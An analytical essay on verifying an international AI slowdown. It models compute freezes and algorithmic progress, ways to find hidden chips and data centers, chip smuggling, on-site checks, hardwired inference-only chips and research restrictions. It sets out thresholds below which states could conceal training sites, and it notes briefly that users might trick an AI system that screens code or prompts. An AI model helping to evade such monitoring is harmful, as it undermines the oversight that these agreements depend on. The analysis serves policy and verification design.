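Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show how much a freeze on training compute could limit AI progress. If capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, better algorithms raise capability without limit even when T is frozen. If capability is min(A, T) × T, they help only until A reaches T, and capability then stops at T². Cunningham and colleagues present the second formula as an extreme case. They also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, so this pattern might not continue under a freeze. With compute fixed for years, developers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

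Whitfill and colleagues model the strongest form of dependence, in which compute for experiments is the only input to research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When compute grows steadily, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to its growth rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the overall rate of AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume this partly because it is simple. They tested one implication on two families of models, and the results were broadly consistent with it but would also fit other theories.

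If experimental compute stops growing, the equation implies that algorithmic progress slows gradually but does not stop. After t years, it runs at 1/(1 + λct) of its original speed. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, λ is one half. With the growth rates used above, algorithmic progress then loses half its speed in about 15 months and three quarters in a little under four years. The slowdown factor for AI as a whole averages 6 over five years and 9 over ten. If research speed is proportional to compute (λ = 1), the factor averages 9 over five years and 14 over ten.

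This result is weaker if the number of human researchers keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model and that staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of 2 to 3 each year. They assume that an input's share of spending reflects its contribution. Under that assumption, if compute were frozen while staff tripled every year, algorithms would eventually improve at a third of their former speed. The resulting slowdown factor would be about 7, but no company could keep tripling its staff for long.

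No one has reliably measured how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive. But OpenAI would be unlikely to spend nine tenths of its research compute on experiments if they contributed little. So the bottom of the range, a factor of about 2.5 for a freeze on all chips, looks too low for a freeze that lasts several years. It is still a fair estimate for the first months of a freeze, and for a rule that caps only the size of training runs.

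### What automated research changes

AI systems that do research add to the workforce without anyone hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would let AI progress accelerate with no growth in compute or human labor, which is close to the situation under a freeze. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- Each percent of sustained growth in research effort has brought about 1 percent of growth in algorithmic efficiency.
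- Each log unit of effective compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Each point on the index raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, which happens when one index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies did not yet show a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 percent a point. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6, so with compute frozen, better AI would not keep algorithmic progress accelerating, but it would make the slowdown more gradual. By the same reasoning as before, algorithmic progress would take a little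 over twice as long to lose half its speed.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Engineers probably overstate their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely too high. But 9 percent could be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and the latest index points have probably been worth more than the early ones. The survey also dates from April 2026, before the release of several stronger models. If the figure passes 15 percent, algorithmic progress could speed up even with compute frozen. A compute freeze would then matter less each year, as in the lower rows of the table above.

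Automated researchers also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If chips are limited, each automated researcher leaves less computing power for experiments. A company could get around the limit for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research, so an agreement that freezes the total number of chips would not immediately cap the computing power used for research.

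METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear measure of success. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns to human labor declined much less. This suggests that today's agents find the easy improvements and then get stuck. Newer agents may get further, and the test covers only one narrow kind of research.

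### Restricting compute or restricting algorithms

At the growth rates most studies report, an agreement that could restrict only one input would slow AI more by restricting compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, freezing compute slows AI by a factor of 2.5, while stopping algorithmic progress completely slows it by a factor of only 1.7. Algorithms become the more important input if they improve more than fivefold a year, as some newer estimates suggest. At tenfold a year, stopping algorithmic progress slows AI by a factor of 2.4 and freezing compute by 1.7, though no government could stop algorithmic progress completely.

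Plan A nevertheless restricts algorithms. It argues that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. If better methods are public, a hidden project can use them without doing the research. If progress instead depends on enormous data centers, the project falls further behind the permitted frontier every year. One member of the group behind the plan accepts that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

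A difficulty with Plan A is that growth in compute would produce progress even if nobody improved an algorithm. According to Forethought's figures, compute in the scenario grows ten-thousandfold by 2040, which is 9.2 log units, or 3.4 years of progress at the recent rate. Plan A can stretch the last year before superintelligence to eleven years only because it also limits what companies may do with their chips, and because automated research would have produced far more progress in that year than in a normal one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, larger runs would also bring efficiency gains from known methods, which no restriction on research can prevent.

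Restricting compute has the advantage of also slowing algorithmic progress. The growth rates above show what it would take to gain the 15 to 30 years that one commenter on Plan A expected from heavy limits on chips. The table gives the delay for systems that would otherwise be one or four years away. In the lower rows, the agreement cuts compute to 1 percent of its present level and freezes it there. Developers then need more than four years to make up for the cut with better algorithms before they can advance further.

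| Compute | Algorithmic progress | Delay for a system one year away | Delay for a system four years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the present level | Full speed, 3 times a year | 1.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Frozen at the present level | Half speed | 3.9 years | 15.7 years |
| Cut to 1 percent | Full speed, 3 times a year | 5.7 years | 10.1 years |
| Cut to 1 percent | Half speed | 12.3 years | 24.1 years |

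A freeze alone would hold off dangerous systems for 15 years only if they are still several years away and algorithmic progress slows considerably. A deep cut comes much closer to 15 years. It could hold them off for longer still, because researchers who have lost 99 percent of their chips may work at less than the assumed half speed. Under the square-root assumption, they would work at a tenth of their former speed, and a system one year away would take more than 60 years. That estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption, which nobody has tested at such low levels of compute.

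Deep cuts to compute give researchers a strong incentive to look for methods that work on a few chips, a drawback the table leaves out. Those are the methods a hidden project needs most. Plan A avoids creating that incentive. An agreement that cuts compute would also have to restrict at least the research into such methods.

The MIRI draft restricts both compute and algorithmic research. Scher, who co-wrote it, guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether governments can check compliance. If research speed follows the square root of effort, algorithms would improve at between a tenth and a third of their former speed. With compute also frozen, AI progress would slow by a factor of 8 to 25. If compute instead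 grew fivefold each year, the same research ban would slow progress by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

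## Finding hidden chips and data centers

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute only for the chips they know about. A government or company could cheat by hiding some chips, and inspectors would then have to find them without knowing how many there are. They could probably use satellite images and public records to find most data centers that hold more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites look much like other buildings, and there is little public evidence on how well a determined state could hide a large one.

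*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems: stopping chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work, making sure that newly made chips enter those facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less compute. Monitoring inside a declared facility covers each chip separately, so it also works for small clusters. New chips pass through very few companies, since TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. A secret factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build today.

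If the agency tracks all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow once the agreement is in force, so the agency only has to search for chips that someone set aside beforehand.

### Sales records and physical counts

Factories have records of how many chips they made, and designers such as Nvidia have records of who bought them. An agency could add up the chips in these records, subtract those that owners declare, and search for the rest. Epoch AI has done part of this from public sources, tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million chips unexplained. They treat that million as a rough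 upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI also uses satellite images and permits to locate large data centers, but the sites it has found house only 15 percent of the world's chips, partly because it looked only for the biggest ones. Rodriguez and Cox may still be right that owners could declare about 99 percent of AI compute. But outsiders have not confirmed this site by site, so an agency would depend heavily on what owners told it.

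Plan A's supporters describe its verification as "trustless", but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. Manufacturers' records help with the declarations because the buyer doesn't write them, but they help less with chips that a country makes for itself. Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures them, so Beijing could have both companies' records altered unless foreign inspectors had watched production. China would have the same worry about chips that Intel makes in the United States.

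Sales records also go out of date when a buyer resells the chips, and physical counts can reveal this. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia cataloged the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count left about 50,000 processors unaccounted for, but it didn't establish where they had gone or whether anyone had broken the law. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

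Small errors in accounting for chips could conceal large clusters. If an agency's count of 20 million chips is off by 1 percent, it can't account for 200,000 of them, enough to fill twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. Chips break, sit in warehouses and change hands, so some discrepancy is normal, and a gap of that size wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

### Satellite images and power use

A large data center is hard to disguise because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better: large flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. A similar hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably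 a warehouse. Images taken over time also show how construction is progressing, and have revealed sites where progress did not match the company's announcements.

Commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering all of China once would cost around $140 million. Sharper images would cost more, but a major government could afford regular coverage and has its own satellites. Interpreting the images is harder than getting them, because data centers vary in layout, operators in hot countries sometimes put substations indoors, and images don't show the chips inside.

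Outside evidence about a known data center can give its approximate capacity without establishing who is using the chips or for what, even when the site is large. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chip supply to estimate that a Nebraska data center holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of power for them. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

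Small sites are harder to find because they need less distinctive cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers looks odd. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site a tenth as large can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

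| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Known data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

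The evidence for a cutoff at 10,000 is thin. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

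The cutoff is also in effect a limit on power, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with similar chips would hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure in the table.

Electricity records could also help find hidden data centers, because these draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A search for sites as small as 1 megawatt would also turn up large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. The method depends on utilities sharing their records, which a cheating government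 could prevent, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them. Electricity records are most useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more electricity than its appearance suggests.

Other methods have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm that an underground site is active, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are little help in searching a whole country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because during training the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the building.

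*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its approval, and some depend on rules about the hardware. Only methods that need no access would work against a country that refuses to join or has stopped cooperating. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop such methods for monitoring AI compute.

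### Insiders and intelligence services

A hidden data center needs people to install the chips, keep them running and do the research. Any of them could tell an inspector what the site is for, which satellite images can't show. MIRI lists whistleblowing among the mechanisms that could work for many kinds of agreements.

A secret project is more likely to leak when more people know about it. If, for illustration, each insider independently had a 2 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project with 50 insiders would have a 64 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 10 insiders an 18 percent chance. Small sites, which need fewer people, are therefore also less likely to be exposed by a leak. Nobody has measured how often such AI projects leak, and a government can reduce the risk by selecting loyal staff, punishing leaks severely and telling most workers very little.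 Informants can also be mistaken or lie.

Intelligence services can recruit insiders, break into computers and intercept messages, but we can't tell from public sources how good they are at finding data centers. In an online discussion of Plan A, one commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70 percent. He assumed that the great powers had already dismantled much of the chip industry and would be highly alert. He gave no calculation for the estimate.

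### How much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state actively conceals a site, an agency could not fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a facility of the larger size difficult to conceal, but say the effects of active concealment are very uncertain.

How much a site with 10,000 H100s matters depends on the limit an agreement sets for training runs. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take a little over two days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁷. To enforce the MIRI draft, which has the lowest limit, inspectors would therefore need to find sites far smaller than they can reliably detect. A higher limit is easier to enforce but lets developers make more progress legally.

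The AI Futures Project has estimated how many chips China could divert in preparation for a deal like Plan A. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China begins a competent diversion effort one year ahead. The group is 80 percent confident that China would acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

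People discussing the plan have quoted several other figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the deal could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large sites, which leaves 1.5 percent. A reader quoted a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the covert project. The scenario's writers have said that one branch of it assumes a covert project with about 500,000, in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029. Using that total for all the figures makes them easier to compare:

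| Figure | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the AI Futures range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Quoted median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the AI Futures range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left after tracking 98.5 percent | 1.5% | 3 million |

These figures are consistent if the 1.5 percent is the high end, rounded. It would then be close to a worst case, and treating it as the expected amount would double the quoted median. The similarity between 1.5 percent and 1.5 million is a coincidence, but it makes them easy to confuse.

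All of these figures are for chips China could get before the deal, and the median does not account for discovery afterwards. The writers are very confident that no covert project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because of improved technology such as lie detectors. Without that technology, they are less sure but still think someone would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, such a project would need nearly 220 megawatts, almost as much as the whole Omaha site has today. To stay below 10 megawatts per site, it would need more than twenty sites.

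The one-year head start is also an assumption. Governments would probably take more than a year to negotiate a deal this large, and much of the negotiation would be public. Unless tracking improved first, a state that expected an agreement could use the extra time to set aside more chips.

### What chip smuggling shows

The best real-world evidence on missing chips comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's AI compute. Nearly three quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025.

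Epoch AI found public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them not yet proven in court. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

To estimate the undetected part, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This share is very uncertain, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. After discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, this method gives a median of about 530,000 chips. A second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers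 by the volume each one handles and gives about 700,000. The two results are close, but this is weak support because each has a roughly tenfold range. Epoch AI averaged them, which also narrowed the final range.

If the median is right and the allegations are accurate, about 360,000 H100-equivalents reached China undetected. That is about 1.6 percent of the stock at the time, slightly more than the high end of what the AI Futures Project expects from a prepared state. The group's estimate assumes only one year of diversion and much better controls than the United States had in 2024 and 2025, so it depends on governments introducing those controls. The world's stock is also growing quickly. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.33 percent of the 200 million in the scenario, so a state would have to divert far more chips in 2029 to hold the same share.

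Export controls and a treaty would use many of the same methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that checks designed for chip exports could also help monitor international AI agreements. These checks only detect violations, so officials still have to investigate and act. In the Supermicro case, the public indictment came long after the US government put a hold on shipments to the front company.

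The main difference between American export controls and a treaty is that China has no duty to enforce the controls. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, and in 2024 reporters found more than 70 distributors offering them online. Under a treaty that Beijing wanted to keep, Chinese police could close those businesses and inspectors could visit the buyers, so private smuggling would probably fall sharply.

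A covert project run by the Chinese government would be harder to stop than private smuggling, because the government controls the police and could draw on its intelligence services and domestic chipmakers. But smugglers need to hide chips only until they sell them, while a covert project would have to keep its chips hidden and running for years. The export record is therefore better evidence of how many chips could go missing before a treaty than of how many could stay hidden under one.

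Smuggled chips would also complicate the initial declarations. China would have to find chips that its companies bought from unofficial dealers, and the United States would have to judge whether the resulting list was complete. Because the estimate of smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, the United States couldn't tell from the total alone whether China had left out a million.

### Combining methods and handling false alarms

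An agency would use many methods at once, and several weak ones can add up to a high detection probability, the chance of finding a violation within a stated time. Suppose an agency has three independent methods, each with a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in a given year. The chance that all three miss it that year is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so the agency has a 66 percent chance of catching it. Over three years, the violator has to escape nine times. The chance of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, so the detection probability rises to 96 percent.

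In practice, detection methods often fail for the same reason. For example, neither satellite images nor utility records would reveal an underground site with its own power supply. The table shows how much these shared failures matter when each method alone still has a 30 percent chance of success in the first year.

| How the three methods are related | Found within one year | Found within three years |
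|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 66% | 96% |
| In any year, they all succeed or all fail | 30% | 66% |
| Half of violators are invisible to every method, and each method finds the others 60 percent of the time | 47% | 50% |

The last row is the most worrying for a long agreement, because more searching after the first year achieves almost nothing. Adding a fourth method helps only if it detects some violators that the others can't. Insiders are valuable for this reason, since a site's cooling and power supply don't directly affect whether its staff talk.

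Spreading a project over many small sites makes each one harder to find but gives the agency more sites to find. If each of twenty sites independently had a 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, the agency would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. It might then find the rest by following suppliers and staff.

More sensitive searches also produce more false alarms. If an agency checks 500 innocent sites with a method that wrongly flags 2 percent of them, it gets ten false alarms every round. If there is also one hidden site, and the method has a 66 percent chance of flagging it, only about one alarm in 16 would be real on average. Searching for smaller sites makes the problem worse. At the same error rate, checking 30,000 data centers of 100 kilowatts or more would produce 600 false alarms, and checking other buildings that use as much power would add more.

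The agency could act only if a second, independent method also flagged a site. If that method had the same error rates, false alarms among the 500 sites would fall from ten a round to one every five rounds, but the chance of catching the hidden site would also fall, from 66 to 44 percent. Sending inspectors to every site the first method flags would avoid much of that loss, because people inside a building can usually tell whether it contains AI chips. But the host countries would have to accept the intrusion. With four rounds a year, the agency would ask to enter about forty innocent sites.

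## Checking declared data centers, chips and research

An agency that had found every data center would still have to know what the chips inside were doing. An owner could claim to be serving customers while part of the site trains a forbidden model. In a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1 percent of the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training outright, in about 23 days. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's total activity to catch this from that total.

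Secretly repeating a recent frontier run would be far harder. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. With 1 percent of those chips, the same training would take around 40 years. Checks that are off by a few percent could therefore enforce a ban on new frontier-scale runs at a single site, but not limits as low as MIRI's. However, a government that diverted 1 percent of the chips at each of a hundred such sites would have enough to train another Astra if it could link them over long distances.

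Software can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of a chip's activity, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but this may stop working as the two become more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of the training run generating answers, which is inference. The chip's owner could also disguise the pattern.

### Six ways to check known chips

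The most detailed overview of the options comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. In their framework, the owner declares which models, data and code it ran. Inspectors then check that the declaration is true, that the declared work obeys the rules, and that it accounts for everything the site did. The paper covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for months, and it describes six approaches:

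| Approach | What it could establish | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran, from records the chip keeps | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Owners could add taps to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing done | Owners could add sensors to existing sites, but cheaters might fool the tests |
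| Whistleblower programs | Whether staff know of a violation | Ready, with unknown effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts conflict | Ready, with unknown effectiveness |
| National intelligence | What informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers reveal | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features in the chip give the closest view of its activity. One of them, secure boot, stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. But a government that relies on these features also has to trust whoever made the chip. China might suspect a hidden flaw in Nvidia's hardware, and the United States might suspect one in Huawei's. Inspectors would need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, which is an open research problem.

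Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because both sides can vet a separate device. Taps work because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. With sensors, inspectors can estimate a site's total computing from its power use, rerun samples of the declared jobs, and check whether the declared jobs account for the total. If they account for only 90 percent, the rest could be a hidden job or ordinary inefficiency, so inspectors need to know how efficiently a site with no hidden jobs would run.

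Baker and colleagues think each approach could verify compliance on its own if it were fully developed. But they expect cheaters could get around the technical approaches until research makes substantial progress. For now, most of the assurance would have to come from people, who may reveal little if a project employs only a few loyal staff.

Some technical checks might slow training before the full systems are ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets out three options and considers at least one of them necessary:

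- Owners prove what at least 95 percent of a site's computation or memory is doing.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which destroys the progress of a training run unless the owner has copied it elsewhere.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing data could carry hidden information.

I know of no prototype that meets any of these thresholds. Even the 95 percent proof would leave 5,000 chips unaccounted for at a site with 100,000. Those chips would take about eight years to complete an Astra-sized run, but less than five days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

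### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need no new technology to monitor a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of chip use. Most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system already exists. Inspectors could also check rules that can't be checked by metering power, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised.

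Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, takes the opposite view. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped does not exist today. The two positions rest mainly on different assumptions about Beijing. If China let foreign inspectors into its companies, an ordinary company would struggle to hide a large training run. But a government could still order a few employees to keep forbidden work out of the records, and inspectors inside known companies would not see a project located elsewhere.

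*The Closing Window* describes two fallbacks for when neither side trusts the monitoring. States could show inspectors everything their chips run, or switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it. Switching them off gives strong assurance but sacrifices the income from inference. These costs can determine whether a pause happens at all. In Gan's model, doubling the cost of monitoring rules cooperation out from the start. Halving it keeps cooperation viable until about month 32 of a pause, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

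### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed building the ban on training into the chips. Under this "hardwired pause", factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody trains on them, and phase them out as replacements arrive. Three members of the group, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, write in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more.

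One kind of inference-only chip has a model's weights fixed in its circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a design to save energy. Training changes a model's weights, so nobody could train a new model in those circuits. Model-specific chips already exist, but buyers have had little reason to want them because the next model makes them outdated, a drawback that a pause would remove.

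The other kind would remain programmable but restrict the operations that training needs, and it might run only approved models. It is harder to secure, because training and inference share much of their arithmetic and a skilled programmer might find a way around the restriction. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals to enforce rules in hardware are still policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build.

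Inspectors would also have to watch chip factories to make sure they produce only permitted chips. Seven of the eight earlier proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only three include factory inspections.

### Whether it could last a decade

The hardwired pause is weakest at the start, when all the world's AI chips can still train models. Once inference-only chips are in production, they could replace the old ones quickly. If they kept total compute growing 3.3-fold a year, their compute would match that of the old stock in about seven months. But manufacturers first have to design the chips and convert their factories, and the Mint article gives no schedule for this. Until then, the plan relies on the monitoring methods described above, which Fithian acknowledges are still in development. Owners would also have to give up expensive chips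 that still work.

Once the old stock is gone, the main danger is unregistered chips that can be used for training. Even if the census missed only 1 percent of chips, that would in principle be enough to train another Astra. Fithian expects few omissions, because chips are expensive and businesses report them to claim tax deductions. This is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply to governments hiding their own chips, since they don't need tax deductions.

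Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a cheater needs, and Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a hidden project has 10,000 chips like those that trained Astra and is building a model that needs ten times Astra's effective compute. To finish in the time OpenAI took to train Astra, it needs algorithms 100 times as efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that would take about 4 years. At half that speed it would take more than 8 years, and at a quarter about 17. The pause would hold off this project for a decade only if algorithmic progress fell to about 40 percent of its former speed or less. For a project with 100,000 chips, it would have to fall to about 20 percent.

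A decade is therefore possible, but the chips alone can't guarantee it. The estimate also depends on both the United States and China taking part. Holliday said the group studied only a plan in which both countries want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so.

### Research on inference-only chips

*AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post, points out that existing models already speed up the development of their successors. Holliday says that AI systems could not improve themselves by training new models on inference-only chips. But they could still use those chips to propose new methods, write code for experiments and generate training data for a hidden project, which could then test the ideas on its own training-capable chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can get more out of an existing model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times,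 so more inference chips would make today's models better researchers without further training.

How much this helps a cheater depends on how many experiments the research needs. If the hidden project can test only a few ideas a week, a million more ideas are of little use. They become more useful if AI systems get good at predicting which ideas will work.

The agreement could approve only models that are bad at AI research, but customers value many of the skills that research requires, above all programming. It could instead screen what people ask the models to do. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for their own automated researchers. Customers could still use the models for AI research, so the screening would have to cover them too.

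### Why research is harder to check than compute

Research is harder to detect than a large training run, because a training run needs a building full of chips and a research idea can fit in a short message. Scher, whose 2026 paper is the main study of how to verify research restrictions, identifies several things that would make verification easier. The large experiments that confirm whether an idea works at scale are easier to detect than small ones. Inspectors could also concentrate on the people able to advance the frontier, who probably number in the tens of thousands. Both advantages shrink as AI systems take over the work, because anyone with chips and a copy of a capable model could then do research without experts. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

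How easily inspectors can check a rule also depends on its wording. They can check a ban on all new training by looking for any training at all, but if the rule bans only research that advances general-purpose AI, they have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms. Eight concern secret projects and include whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organizations such as OpenAI, where inspectors could have AI systems review code or require researchers to register their plans in advance. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to keep capable models and secret methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for world leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders.

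Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and governments could start using both immediately. They could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports on a government would need more than money, so Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum for them and their family. Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. The statements would cost little, but a competent violator would choose employees who lie or don't know about the research.

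Other mechanisms need much more work. Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm which data a developer used to train a model, and users might trick an AI that screens code or prompts. Chips that run only approved models would rely on methods like those that protect films and music from copying, which have a poor record. Polygraphs are available now, but scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher suggests using even a weak signal to decide whom to investigate further, though this would put some innocent people under suspicion.

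### Many small experiments

The hardest violation to catch may be a long series of experiments that each look harmless. About half of the innovations in the two models that Barnett studied took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP to develop, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, could run about 250 experiments of that size in a year. If one in seven led to a 2 percent improvement in training efficiency, the 35 or so improvements would together double it. This assumes that the improvements combine fully and still work in larger models, but many would not.

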